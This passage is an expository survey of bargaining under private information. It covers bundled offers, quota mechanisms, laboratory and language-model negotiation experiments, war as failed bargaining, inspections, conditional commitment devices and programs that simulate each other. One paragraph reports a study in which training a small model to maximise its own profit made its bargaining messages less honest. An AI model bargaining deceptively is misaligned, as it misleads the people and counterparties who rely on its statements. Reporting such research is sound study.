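which means that *M* is at most 7.37. The same steps applied to the least she can get show that it is at least 7.37. The buyer gets the remaining 6.63. These are the shares that Ariel Rubinstein found in 1982 for two people who take turns to propose how to divide a sum of money. They add up to 14, so nothing is wasted.

Lying about her costs wouldn't help the seller. The buyer insists on 6.63 and there is never more than 14 to share, so she can get at most 7.37, which an honest offer already brings her. A lie that changed which rugs he took would only shrink the total.

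This guarantee holds in the strong sense, since every equilibrium is efficient and the traders agree at once. The designer doesn't need to know the prior, because the rules don't involve probabilities. Jackson and colleagues show that the same rules also work for household chores and shared investments. The traders do need to know the total and how patient the other one is. The argument above never uses the odds that a particular rug is the one to leave out, so it should also work for two traders who disagree about those odds or have no idea of them.

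The richest version of the rules lets a trader name a price for every possible bundle, which means 1,048,576 prices for 20 rugs. When a bundle's value is the sum of the values of its rugs, the seller can make the same offer with 21 numbers, one cost for each rug and one margin. When rugs are worth more or less together than separately, she may need the full list.

### One rug at a time

The efficiency disappears if the rules force the traders to price each rug separately. Suppose the seller has only two rugs, neither of which costs her anything, and the buyer values one at 2 and the other at 10. She doesn't know which is which. The buyer values the pair at 12, so it is efficient to trade both rugs immediately. If she can name a price for the pair, she asks 6.32 and he accepts.

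If she has to price each rug separately and he can take either, she can sell both at once only by asking 2 or less for each, because he won't pay more than 2 for one of them. That brings her at most 4. She can instead ask more and expect to sell only the better rug this week.

To see how much this brings, let *L* be the least the seller can get in any equilibrium when it is her turn. If the buyer refuses both rugs, he can get at most 12 − 0.9*L* next week, which is worth 0.9(12 − 0.9*L*) today. If he buys the better rug at a price *p*, he gains 10 − *p* now, and his turn to make an offer for the other rug next week is worth 0.95 to him today. So he accepts any price up to 0.15 + 0.81*L*. The seller can also expect 0.85 from next week's sale, so she gets 1 + 0.81*L* in total. She can't get less than that in any equilibrium, so *L* is at least 5.26. This is more than 4, so she doesn't sell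 both rugs in the first week in any equilibrium.

The waste here is certain but may be small. If the second rug changes hands a week late, the traders lose 0.20 out of 12. *More Goods Means More Commitment* (2026) studies a seller who makes repeated offers for a large number of goods, and finds that the total gain per good tends to the same amount whether the two sides negotiate over the goods jointly or separately. But when bundles are allowed and there are enough goods, the seller won't stick to separate negotiations, because she does better by first offering everything as one bundle.

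Bundling also makes plain talk more believable. According to *Credible Comparisons in Multi-Issue Bargaining*, a person about to receive a single offer covering two issues can credibly say which matters more to them, even though the two sides want opposite things on each. The proposer then concedes more on that issue, and agreement becomes more likely. If the two sides bargain over the issues separately, the person lies about which one matters more.

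### Rationing the reports

In 2007, Jackson and Sonnenschein had already designed a mechanism that limits lying by linking many decisions. Suppose a seller and a buyer negotiate over 100 rugs. For each rug, the seller's cost is equally likely to be 0 or 8, and the buyer's value is equally likely to be 2 or 10, with every draw independent of the others. A mediator requires the seller to report each cost for exactly 50 rugs and the buyer to report each value for exactly 50. The mediator then completes every sale in which the reported value exceeds the reported cost, at the price halfway between the two.

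A seller with a single rug that costs her 0 gains by claiming a cost of 8, as the weak seller did in Myerson's sale. With the quota, that lie uses up one of her 50 reports of 8, so she has to report 0 for a rug that costs her 8. The mediator always sells this second rug, at an average price of 3, so she loses 5 on it. She expects to gain 3.50 from the pair if she reports both costs honestly, and to lose 0.50 if she swaps the two reports.

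The result is only nearly efficient, because the seller rarely has exactly 50 rugs of each kind. She typically has to misreport about four, and the share she misreports shrinks as the number of rugs grows.

The quotas come from the prior, though, so the mechanism can fail badly if the prior is wrong. Suppose only 20 of the seller's 100 rugs cost her nothing. To fill the quota, she has to report a cost of 0 for 30 rugs that cost her 8 each. She expects to lose 65 overall, so she would rather not take part.

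In one version of Jackson and colleagues' negotiations, the traders choose the quotas themselves. The seller proposes how many rugs she will list at each cost and the total gain she wants. If the buyer accepts, she must produce a list that fits her proposal, and he then picks the rugs or walks away. A seller with 20 low-cost rugs proposes to list 20 at that cost. This version gets the benefit of rationed reports without anyone outside the deal needing to know the prior.

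### When the total is uncertain

The example of four rugs with exactly one of each pairing is contrived. Jackson and colleagues justify it as an approximation to a deal with many independent parts, in which the good and bad surprises roughly cancel out. With independent rugs and equal odds, each rug adds 3.50 to the total on average, but the total for 100 rugs still typically differs from its average of 350 by about 11%. Reducing that to 1% takes 10,000 rugs. Few contracts have 100 equally important clauses, so the traders would usually have to learn the total some other way, such as from experience of similar deals.

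Even a tiny doubt can bring inefficient equilibria back. In one of Jackson and colleagues' examples, a buyer values a single good at 10, and the seller's cost is almost certainly 8 but might be 0. Prices are in whole dollars, and a gain next period is worth 80% as much as the same gain today. If the cost were certain to be 8, they would trade immediately at 9. With the slightest doubt, there is an equilibrium in which the seller opens at 10 whatever her cost, the buyer refuses, and they trade at 9 one period later, losing 20% of the gain. She can't avoid the delay by opening at 9, because he would take any opening price other than 10 as proof that her cost is 0 and would then refuse to pay more than 5.

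The usual definitions of equilibrium allow such an extreme conclusion from one unexpected offer. Jackson and colleagues exclude it by assuming that players sometimes pick an offer at random by mistake, so the buyer can explain an unexpected offer as a mistake. If he was 99.9% sure that the cost was 8, and a seller of either kind names any given price by mistake at least 1% of the time, he must still be at least 90% sure after hearing the offer.

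Under this assumption, and with independent values, the version in which traders propose the quotas achieves nearly all of the gain once there are enough goods. This holds in every equilibrium in which a trader's offers depend only on how many goods they value at each level. The loss per good shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of goods. More goods are needed when mistakes are rarer.

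More goods don't help if their values move together. Suppose every rug costs the seller 0 if she needs cash and 8 if she doesn't, and the buyer values either every rug at 2 or every rug at 10. Bargaining over a hundred rugs is then the same as bargaining over one large rug, so the 95% limit applies again.

Knowing the size of the best deal may also not be enough if a trader has an outside offer that the other doesn't know about. *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information* (van Damme and Lang, 2022) studies two people who know that any failure to agree would be wasteful, but not what the other would get if they failed. If they are dividing a fixed amount of money, the division in an efficient mechanism can't depend on those fallback payoffs. Suppose there is 14 to divide, and one rug seller in a hundred has a rival offer worth 8 to her. An efficient mechanism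 that she would accept has to give every seller at least 8.

Still, some deals stay efficient when the total gain from trade is very uncertain. Suppose a seller has two rugs that cost her 0 and 8. The buyer values one at 2 and the other at 10, and either rug is equally likely to be the one he values at 10. If he values the rug that costs her 0 at 10, they should trade only that rug, for a gain of 10. Otherwise they should trade both, for a gain of 4. In slides for a 2018 lecture, *Negotiation as the Art of the Deal*, Sonnenschein, Jackson and colleagues show that the right trade always happens if the price is 5 for the rug that costs her 0 alone and 12 for both.

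A buyer who values the cheaper rug at 10 takes it alone, and both he and the seller gain 5. A buyer who values it at 2 takes both rugs and breaks even, while the seller gains 4. If the seller named the wrong rug as the cheaper one, she would sometimes accept 5 for a rug that costs her 8.

Bargaining over the single rug went wrong because either trader could pose as a tougher bargainer. Here every seller's rugs cost 8 in total and every buyer's are worth 12 in total, so a trader can lie only about which rug has which cost or value, and doesn't benefit from doing so. Jackson and colleagues show that free negotiation has an efficient equilibrium in this example when an offer names one rug, a price for it and a price for both. All the equilibria are efficient only if we also assume that the person who hears the offer believes what it implies about the named rug. It is an open question how far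 efficiency extends beyond such examples.

### Two assets and who owns them

Two assets are too few for averaging to help, and who owns what at the start can determine whether efficient trade is possible, as it did for the two half-owners. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi-Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa and Skreta, 2026) gives each of two people three secret values, one for each asset alone and one for the pair. Assets are complements if the pair is worth more than the two separately, and substitutes if it is worth less. The table shows when some mechanism can be efficient, voluntary and unsubsidised.

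| | Complements | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| One person owns both assets | Impossible | Can be possible |
| Each person owns one asset | Can be possible | Impossible |

Suppose two neighbouring plots of land are too small to build on separately, so each is worthless alone. The pair is worth a secret amount between 0 and 1 to each person, with all amounts equally likely. If one person owns both plots, this is the original sale between a seller and a buyer, which needs a subsidy of 1/6.

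If each person owns one plot, they can use the half-owners' rule. The person who reports the higher value takes everything and pays the other a third of that value. Both end up at least as well off as if they had kept their one useless plot.

The pattern reverses for substitutes. When each person owns one asset, each is the seller of one and a possible buyer of the other, and has a reason to lie about the value of both. But a person who owns two substitutes may be glad to get rid of one. Figueroa and Skreta's examples include patents with maintenance fees and licences with costly obligations. In an ordinary sale, the hardest person to satisfy is a seller who values the object so highly that she has nothing to gain from trade. An owner who would be better off with one asset than with two can gain from trade even when she values the assets highly, so a smaller payment is enough to get her to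 take part. This requires that the pair can be worth less than one of the assets alone, which is plausible for patents but not for rugs.

Figueroa and Skreta test a case by using Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments, set as low as voluntary participation allows, and checking whether the mediator breaks even on average. When each person owns one plot, the winner pays the mediator the loser's value, so the mediator never loses money under any prior. When one person owns both plots, the mediator loses money on every trade, as in the original sale.

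### In the laboratory

Jackson and colleagues tested their theory in controlled experiments and report that people can trade efficiently despite a lot of private information if the negotiation rules are rich enough. They also ran experiments in which the total was unknown or only roughly known.

Bochet, Khanna and Siegenthaler (2023), in *Beyond Dividing the Pie*, separated the effects of bargaining rules and information. Pairs of subjects bargained by computer over three items, about half of which were worth trading, and could make, accept and reject offers at any time. In one version, they could name a price for any combination of items, while in the other they had to price each item separately. Some pairs knew neither the total gain nor which items to trade, some knew only the total, and some knew everything.

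Subjects who knew only the total did almost as well as those who knew everything when they could price combinations. When they had to price items separately, they did about as badly as those who knew nothing, and they reached fewer agreements than subjects who had not been told the total. Knowing the total was therefore useful only under rules that let people bargain over it, as Jackson and colleagues' theory predicts.

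But the theory also predicts full efficiency, which the subjects did not reach. Bochet and colleagues estimate that once subjects knew the total and could price combinations, the critical obstacle was their attitudes to risk and fairness rather than private information. Better information led to more agreements when there was little to gain. When there was a lot to gain, subjects who knew the total held out for a larger share and risked getting nothing, or disagreed about whether an equal split was fair. The theory omits these attitudes, since its traders know exactly how patient the other is and never refuse an offer out of resentment.

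Subjects also didn't start with the offers the theory recommends. They usually began with single items and turned to combinations later. Their offers on combinations started out more aggressive and came close to the theoretical ones only after some back and forth. Bochet and colleagues advise negotiators not to settle the easy issues first, because that leaves less to trade against the hard ones. The most common pattern was for each side to move halfway towards the other's last demand. Subjects took turns without being told to.

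Outside the laboratory, Jackson and colleagues point to strikes, which would be common if private information often blocked agreement between unions and employers. According to figures they take from John Kennan, the United States lost no more than half a per cent of working days to strikes in any year from 1948 to 2005. A labour contract, unlike the sale of one used car, covers pay, pensions, hours, holidays and much else, so the two sides have many terms to trade off. The figures fit the theory, but they don't show that bundling is why strikes are rare, since unions and employers also deal with each other for years and have a lot to lose from a dispute.

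Recent studies have run similar tests on language models. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had five models bargain against copies of themselves over cheap groceries, in up to six rounds of the split-the-difference auction with messages. The buyer's value was always above the seller's cost, so a deal was always worthwhile, and the models made one at least 97.5% of the time, even when neither side knew the other's value. Oddly, the side with less information got the larger share. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, the buyer got 70% of the gain when only the seller knew both values, and 32% when only the buyer did. Training a small model to maximise its own profit made it a stronger bargainer and its messages less honest, and training buyer and seller together reduced the total gain. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between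 models over supply contracts in which only the buyer knew the demand. The models agreed 98.9% of the time, on contracts worth 95.4% of the first best. But they took about three rounds, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical benchmark, and the delay reduced their gain by between 21% and 34%.

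## Two states near war that can prove what they know

A war, like a strike, wastes something the two sides could have shared. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) gives the example of two states that can divide 100 dollars or fight over it. War costs each state 20 dollars, and each has an even chance of winning everything. Fighting is therefore worth 30 dollars to each, and any split that gives each at least 31 dollars is better for both.

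A peaceful split that both states prefer to war exists whenever war is costly, the states agree on the odds of winning, neither likes to gamble, and they can divide the prize finely enough. So Fearon argues that an explanation of war has to show why rational leaders missed a deal both would have preferred, not just that a leader expected to gain from fighting. His two main answers are that leaders have private information and can gain by misstating it, and that they may be unable to commit to keeping a deal.

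### A weak army or a strong one

Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 1 to each, and war lowers each side's payoff by 0.1. State 2's army is either weak or strong, and only state 2 knows which.

| | State 2 is weak | State 2 is strong |
|---|---|---|
| State 2's chance of winning a war | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| State 2's payoff from war | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| State 1's payoff from war | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Shares for state 2 that neither side would fight over | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.6 to 0.8 |

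Both states know that peace always gives them 0.2 more in total than war. When a seller and a buyer both knew that a sale was worthwhile, a fixed price was enough. The territory is harder to divide because strength that raises state 2's payoff from war lowers state 1's by the same amount, and no single share suits both states in both columns.

Let *q* be the probability that state 2 is strong, and suppose state 1 makes a final offer. It can offer 0.6, which either type accepts, and keep 0.4. Or it can offer 0.2, which only a weak state 2 accepts, for an expected payoff of 0.8(1 − *q*) + 0.2*q* = 0.8 − 0.6*q*. The low offer is better for state 1 if *q* is below 2/3, and a strong state 2 then goes to war. At *q* = 0.6, state 1 prefers an expected 0.44 to a certain 0.40, so it makes the low offer and war breaks out 60% of the time.

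Other rules can do better. If a mediator proposes a fixed share of 0.6 for state 2 and the states cannot bargain over it, every type of state 2 accepts. State 1 gets 0.4 from the proposal and expects 0.6 − 0.4*q* from war, so it accepts if *q* is at least 1/2.

Below 1/2, no exchange of unverified messages can guarantee peace. If war never happens, state 2's payoff is its share of the territory. If one way of negotiating brought a larger average share than another, both types would choose it, so a weak and a strong state 2 must get the same average share. A strong state 2 would go to war rather than accept less than 0.6, which leaves state 1 at most 0.4, less than it expects from war.

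Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, used the revelation principle to prove a general version of this result for two states that both have secret strengths and can still go to war after hearing the final terms. Rules that always keep the peace exist exactly when the average chances of winning for each state's strongest type add up to no more than 1 plus the combined cost of war. In the example, the sum is (0.7 − 0.4*q*) + 0.7 and the combined cost is 0.2, which again gives *q* ≥ 1/2. If the condition fails, an outsider can keep the peace by paying the shortfall, which is only 0.04 at *q* = 0.4.

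Without a subsidy, the best rules at *q* = 0.4 still lead to war 10% of the time, compared with 40% under final offers. State 2 privately tells a mediator whether it is weak or strong. If it says "weak", the mediator proposes a share of 0.6 or 0.4 for state 2 with equal probability. If it says "strong", the mediator proposes 0.6 three times in four and otherwise withdraws, and the states fight. A weak state 2 expects 0.5 from either answer, so it gains nothing by lying. These rules work only if the states cannot resume talks after the mediator withdraws, because state 1 then knows that it faces a strong army and would rather offer 0.6 than fight.

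Secrets about the cost of war are less dangerous. If both states know that each has an even chance of winning, and only the costs are secret, an equal split is better than war for both states, whatever their costs. Fey and Ramsay showed that a state with a lower cost of war can then expect a better outcome than one with a higher cost only if there is some risk of war.

### A better fallback without a better deal

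Van Damme and Lang show that when two people always agree on how to divide a fixed amount, and what each will have if the talks fail is secret, improving that fallback doesn't bring a better deal, contrary to the advice in negotiation guides. In their model each secret affects only its owner's fallback, while in the war example each secret affects both sides' fallbacks, but the obstacle is the same.

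One might get around it when the fallbacks are correlated, as the road's organiser did with bets on a neighbour's report. Suppose two people can divide 14, and exactly one of them has a rival offer worth 6, while the other's fallback is worth 1. If only one claims to have the offer, that person gets 9 and the other gets 5. If both or neither claim it, there is no deal. Honesty is an equilibrium because a lie by either person would leave both with their fallbacks, which are worth less than their shares of the deal.

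This works only because honest claims never contradict each other. If both or neither might have an offer, however unlikely that is, the rule sometimes destroys a worthwhile deal. A rule that never does so always hands out 14, so whatever a report gains for one person it takes from the other. In games of this kind, each player has a value, an average payoff they can secure by reporting at random with suitable odds, and the two values add up to 14. No type would accept less than their own value, and if some type expected more, the other person would on average get less than their own value. So every type expects exactly their value. A bet between the two can't change this, though van Damme and Lang found that correlation can help when there are three people.

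Compte and Jehiel (2009), in *Veto Constraint in Mechanism Design*, reached a similar conclusion about parties who can always take their outside option and never receive a subsidy. If each has private information, some inefficiency is inevitable, however that information is correlated. A state with a strong army can therefore get a larger share without any risk of war only if something other than its word backs up its claim to be strong.

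### Evidence that comes out by itself

Inspectors could provide that evidence. Suppose state 2 can let them assess its army, and the states then settle by giving state 2 a share equal to state 1's estimate of its chance of winning. That chance is equally likely to be 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 or 0.7. If state 2 never invited inspectors, whatever its chance, state 1 would estimate 0.5. State 2 would therefore do better to prove a chance of 0.6 or 0.7. State 1 would then estimate 0.4 when state 2 invited no inspectors, so state 2 would prove a chance of 0.5 too. That would lower the estimate to 0.35, so state 2 would also prove a chance of 0.4. If state 2 still invited no inspectors, state 1 would infer that its chance was 0.3.

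Paul Milgrom and Sanford Grossman each described this *unravelling* in 1981. It needs no commitments and no probabilities beyond those state 1 uses to interpret silence. Each type gets the share that matches its strength, and nobody fights. But state 1 must be sure that state 2 could have invited the inspectors. If inspections are expensive or might be impossible, state 2 may have a strong army even if it doesn't invite them.

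Unravelling is also weaker when the other side has all the bargaining power. If state 1 makes a final offer, it gives a proven strong army exactly 0.6, the same as that army expects from war. A strong state 2 is then indifferent to inviting inspectors, so there is a peaceful equilibrium and also one with war. Being able to prove its strength can even hurt state 2. At *q* = 0.7, state 1 offers 0.6 to everyone if nobody can prove anything. If the strong prove their strength, state 1 infers that a silent state 2 is weak and offers it only 0.2, so state 2's average payoff falls from 0.6 to 0.48. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies this kind of relationship, in which the uninformed side, if it knew everything, would offer the other only just enough to accept. It finds that the informed side can be worse off in some equilibria than if it had no evidence.

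### When the inspectors see too much

In an example from *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023), state 2 also has a weak point, which is equally likely to be in either of two places. State 1 can attack one of them by surprise. Suppose that if state 1 guesses correctly, it gains 0.05 and state 2 loses 0.25, and if it guesses wrong, it loses 0.10. State 1 would lose 0.025 on average by guessing, so it doesn't attack.

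Inspectors who assess the army will also find the weak point, and state 1 will then attack it. State 1 would concede at most 0.8 of the territory rather than fight. Even if a strong state 2 got that much, the attack would leave it with 0.55. It would get 0.6 from war, so it keeps the inspectors out, and the ability to prove its strength doesn't help.

A result by Hagenbach and colleagues, which DiGiovanni and Clifton cite, helps explain the difference. Players reveal all their private information if there is no cycle of types who would each like to pass for the next. Strength alone creates no cycle, because a weak army wants to pass for a strong one but not the reverse. The location of a weak point does create one, because a state whose weak point is in the north wants state 1 to think the weak point is in the south, and vice versa.

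Better inspection could help if it let state 2 prove its strength without exposing its weak point. Ordinary disclosure would then be enough, as DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022) point out in *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, an earlier version of the work. They doubt that such selective proof will always be possible. An AI system might have to show its source code or all the parameters of its neural network to prove one fact about itself, which would reveal much else that others could exploit.

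### Devices that disclose only to each other

The other remedy is to make disclosure depend on what the other side has bound itself to do. Suppose each state can adopt a *commitment device*, a binding rule that determines what its owner reveals and does, given the devices that the others have adopted. The states use a matching pair:

- State 2's device admits the inspectors and accepts a share of 0.7 if the army is strong and 0.3 if it is weak, provided that state 1 has adopted the matching device. Otherwise it keeps the inspectors out and fights.
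- State 1's device grants those shares and leaves the weak point alone, provided that state 2 has adopted the matching device. Otherwise it fights.

If either state adopts any other device, there is war without an inspection, and that state gets 0.1 less than under the agreement. A weak state 2 would prefer to get 0.7, but the inspectors would see that its army is weak. State 1 can't read the report and then attack, because its device rules that out. Peace is therefore an equilibrium for every *q*.

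DiGiovanni and Clifton proved that this works beyond the example. Call a set of expected payoffs *feasible* if the players could produce it by acting on everyone's true types, perhaps with a shared lottery. Call it *individually rational* if, for each player, the others have a joint punishment under which no type of that player can expect more than its payoff in the set. With devices that can act and disclose conditionally, the equilibrium payoffs are exactly those that are feasible and individually rational. In particular, every ex post efficient outcome that gives each type at least its punishment payoff can be reached in equilibrium.

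To prove it, give every player a device that discloses its owner's type to each player with a matching device. If all devices match, everyone learns everyone's type and the devices play the target outcome. If one player switches to another device, the others still disclose their types to one another but not to that player, and carry out the punishment. They don't need to know that player's type, because the same punishment works against every type. By the definition of individual rationality, the player can't gain by switching. Conversely, no equilibrium can give a player less than the punishment payoff, because that player could switch to a device that plays the best response.

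*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) notes that no one-sided commitment leads to cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, since the other player would just defect. In 2010, Kalai, Kalai, Lehrer and Samet solved this problem for games without private information with earlier versions of these devices, in which each player's commitment depends on the other's. Françoise Forges extended their result in 2013 to players who have private types they can't prove. The payoffs must then also be incentive compatible, so in the war example without the weak point, Forges's devices ensure peace only if *q* is at least 1/2. Verified disclosure removes the need for incentive compatibility.

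The table shows when some equilibrium is certain to be peaceful. In all rows but the last, the states can't commit to anything.

| What the states can do | Without a weak point | With a weak point |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 makes a final offer, nobody can prove anything | *q* ≥ 2/3 | *q* ≥ 2/3 |
| The best rules, nobody can prove anything | *q* ≥ 1/2 | *q* ≥ 1/2 |
| Inspectors see everything | Any *q* | *q* ≥ 1/2 |
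| Inspectors see only the army's strength | Any *q* | Any *q* |
| Devices disclose conditionally | Any *q* | Any *q* |

The theorem also applies to the sale between a seller and a buyer with values between 0 and 1. Their devices could disclose both values and carry out the sale at a price halfway between them whenever the buyer's value is higher than the seller's. Either would get nothing by refusing, so both take part, and they achieve the first best without a subsidy. The proof that this was impossible relied on a buyer's ability to pass for one with a slightly lower value, which a buyer who has to show evidence can't do.

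### Programs that read each other

Matching devices are brittle because two states go to war if their devices differ in even one word, though the devices would do exactly the same things. Peters and Szentes made this criticism of earlier devices, and DiGiovanni and Clifton respond with computer programs that base their actions on what the other programs would do.

They build on a program that Caspar Oesterheld devised for the Prisoner's Dilemma. With a small probability *ε*, the program cooperates unconditionally. Otherwise it simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's move. If both players use this program, each simulation starts another until one cooperates unconditionally. Each level above then copies that move, so both players cooperate. Against a program that always defects, it defects except with probability *ε*.

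When players have private information, a program must also determine whether to disclose it. DiGiovanni and Clifton's program discloses to players whose programs also disclose and either cooperate or help punish cheaters. The random numbers that stop the simulations come from a shared source, so all copies stop simulating at the same moment. The programs have no access to their depth in the simulation, because a program that could detect it was being simulated could cooperate there and cheat in the real game.

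A player may still gain a little by cheating. If *u* is the largest payoff in the game, a player can gain at most *u*((1 − *ε*)⁻² − 1) by switching programs, or about 2% of *u* when *ε* is 1%. But the simulations are certain to stop only after two successive levels both draw the small chance. At 1%, this takes about 10,000 levels on average, and the number of program calls can grow exponentially with depth. Raising *ε* to 10% cuts the average to about 110 levels but raises the bound on the gain to about 23% of *u*.

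In practice, a state would also have to show that the program it published controls its behaviour, and a reader of the program might find the secrets in it. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping private information in a separate module, or letting copies of two AI agents inspect each other inside a sealed box that deletes its contents if a copy tries to leak anything. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* objects that players may find it impractical to reveal their strategies or code, and that their commitments may be incompatible. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that separately developed systems may be unable to verify each other, and describe their result as an ideal standard that no human institution or AI system met when they wrote.

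### Which agreement, and at what odds

The theorem guarantees efficiency only in the weak sense, because bad equilibria remain. If each state adopts a device that commits it to fight whatever the other does, neither can gain by switching to a peaceful device alone. There are also many peaceful equilibria, and the states disagree about which is best. State 1 might adopt a device that grants 0.65 to a strong army and 0.25 to a weak one, while state 2 adopts one that requires 0.75 and 0.35. Both would prefer either agreement to war, but their devices don't match, so they fight. Programs that judge behaviour have the same problem, since each must specify which outcome counts as cooperation.

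The theorem also assumes a common prior, which determines what each type expects from the agreement and from the punishment. The agreement on 0.7 and 0.3 doesn't need that assumption. State 1 gets 0.3 from a strong state 2 instead of 0.2 from war, and 0.7 from a weak one instead of 0.6. State 2 also gains 0.1 whatever its type. Both states therefore do better by accepting at every *q*, even if they don't know *q*, hold a set of values for it or disagree about it. The halfway price in the sale has the same advantage. If an agreement left state 1 worse off than war against a strong army but made up for it against a weak one, whether state 1 should accept would depend on *q*.

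Even an agreement that doesn't need *q* can fail if a type turns up that nobody had thought of. A device that gives state 2 a share equal to its actual chance of winning can handle an army with a chance of 0.9, but a device that lists only "weak" and "strong" can't. Its owner has then committed to a plan before thinking of a possibility that matters.

### Two states that both expect to win

The agreement gives state 2 a share equal to its chance of winning, so the states must agree on that chance after seeing all the evidence. Fearon quotes the historian Geoffrey Blainey, who held that "wars usually begin when two nations disagree on their relative strength". Private information can cause such a disagreement, and disclosure then removes it. Suppose each state's army is equally likely to be strong or weak, a strong army beats a weak one 90% of the time, and equal armies have even chances.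 If both are strong, each expects to win with probability 0.7. After they show each other their armies, both lower their estimates to 0.5 and can settle.

Now suppose both have seen everything, and state 1 still expects to win with probability 0.8 while state 2 expects to win with probability 0.7. State 1 wants at least 0.7 of the territory to stay at peace, and state 2 wants at least 0.6. These demands add up to 1.3, so no split satisfies both. In general, peace is possible only if the two estimates add up to no more than 1 plus the combined cost of war. Here the estimates add up to 1.5, and the limit is 1.2. Neither state has anything left to disclose, and a conditional device doesn't help, because each would prefer the punishment to any agreement the other would accept.

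Fearon accepts Harsanyi's argument for a common prior, so he attributes leaders' different conclusions from the same facts about weapons and tactics to the limits of their reasoning. He finds this entirely plausible as a cause of war but doesn't count it as a rationalist explanation. Whatever the explanation is called, two states whose general staffs have studied the same maps can still disagree. As with Ruth and Dan's bet on rain, whether their war counts as wasteful depends on whose odds one uses, but at any shared odds it destroys 0.2.

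### Limiting the damage

If the states can't agree on a split, they may still agree to make the conflict less destructive. Suppose they adopt rules of war that cut each side's cost from 0.1 to 0.02 without changing who would win. Each then gains 0.08, whatever the odds of winning and whichever side is right about them. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer call this kind of change a *safe Pareto improvement*. Each player commits to change how it plays if the others do too, and the result is certain to be at least as good for everyone as it would otherwise have been.

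*Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2024) gives an example in which two parties replace a war with a lottery for the territory that gives each the same chance of winning as the war would. This avoids the whole cost of war, and Fearon mentions that Mafia families have used lotteries to share out construction contracts for a similar reason. But both parties have to know the odds. The two optimists can't use the lottery, since state 1 would want at least a 0.7 chance of winning it and state 2 at least 0.6.

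There are usually many safe improvements, so players can also clash over which to adopt. Macé and colleagues showed how to secure a minimum for each player without agreeing on one. The minimum is what a player gets from their least favourite efficient outcome. Everyone gets at least that much if each player adds a suitable clause to their strategy for the case in which their demands conflict, and no player does worse by adding it. For example, if the only possible treaties split the territory 80–20, 50–50 or 20–80, the minimum is 0.2 for each state, however badly the negotiations go.

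A higher minimum could weaken the incentive to add the clause. If conflicting demands gave each state 0.35, a state that would have accepted 0.2 could do better by making a conflicting demand. The other state might then prefer to leave the clause out. With a minimum of 0.2, a state gains nothing by refusing even the worst treaty.

How much this helps depends on how bad the conflict would be. If the states can divide the territory in any way, the worst efficient outcome for either is to give up all of it, so the minimum is 0. Each state in the example expects at least 0.2 from war, so a minimum of 0 adds nothing. If war reduced each side's payoff by 2, as a nuclear war might, even certain victory would be worth −1, and the clause would protect both states from that loss. The outcome might still be far from efficient.

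The proof assumes that the players know each other's payoffs and possible strategies, make credible commitments at the same time, and don't expect the others to bargain harder because of the clause. Macé and colleagues expect conditional disclosure to extend the proof to private information. Simultaneous commitment may be the harder assumption to meet. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) drops it, along with the assumption that players reach an equilibrium, but still leaves out private information. Two AI agents can bind themselves at different times and in stages, and may end up locked into demands for 50% and 70% of the same resource. An agent may refuse to learn what the other has committed to, so that the other gains nothing by committing early, but the other can do the same.
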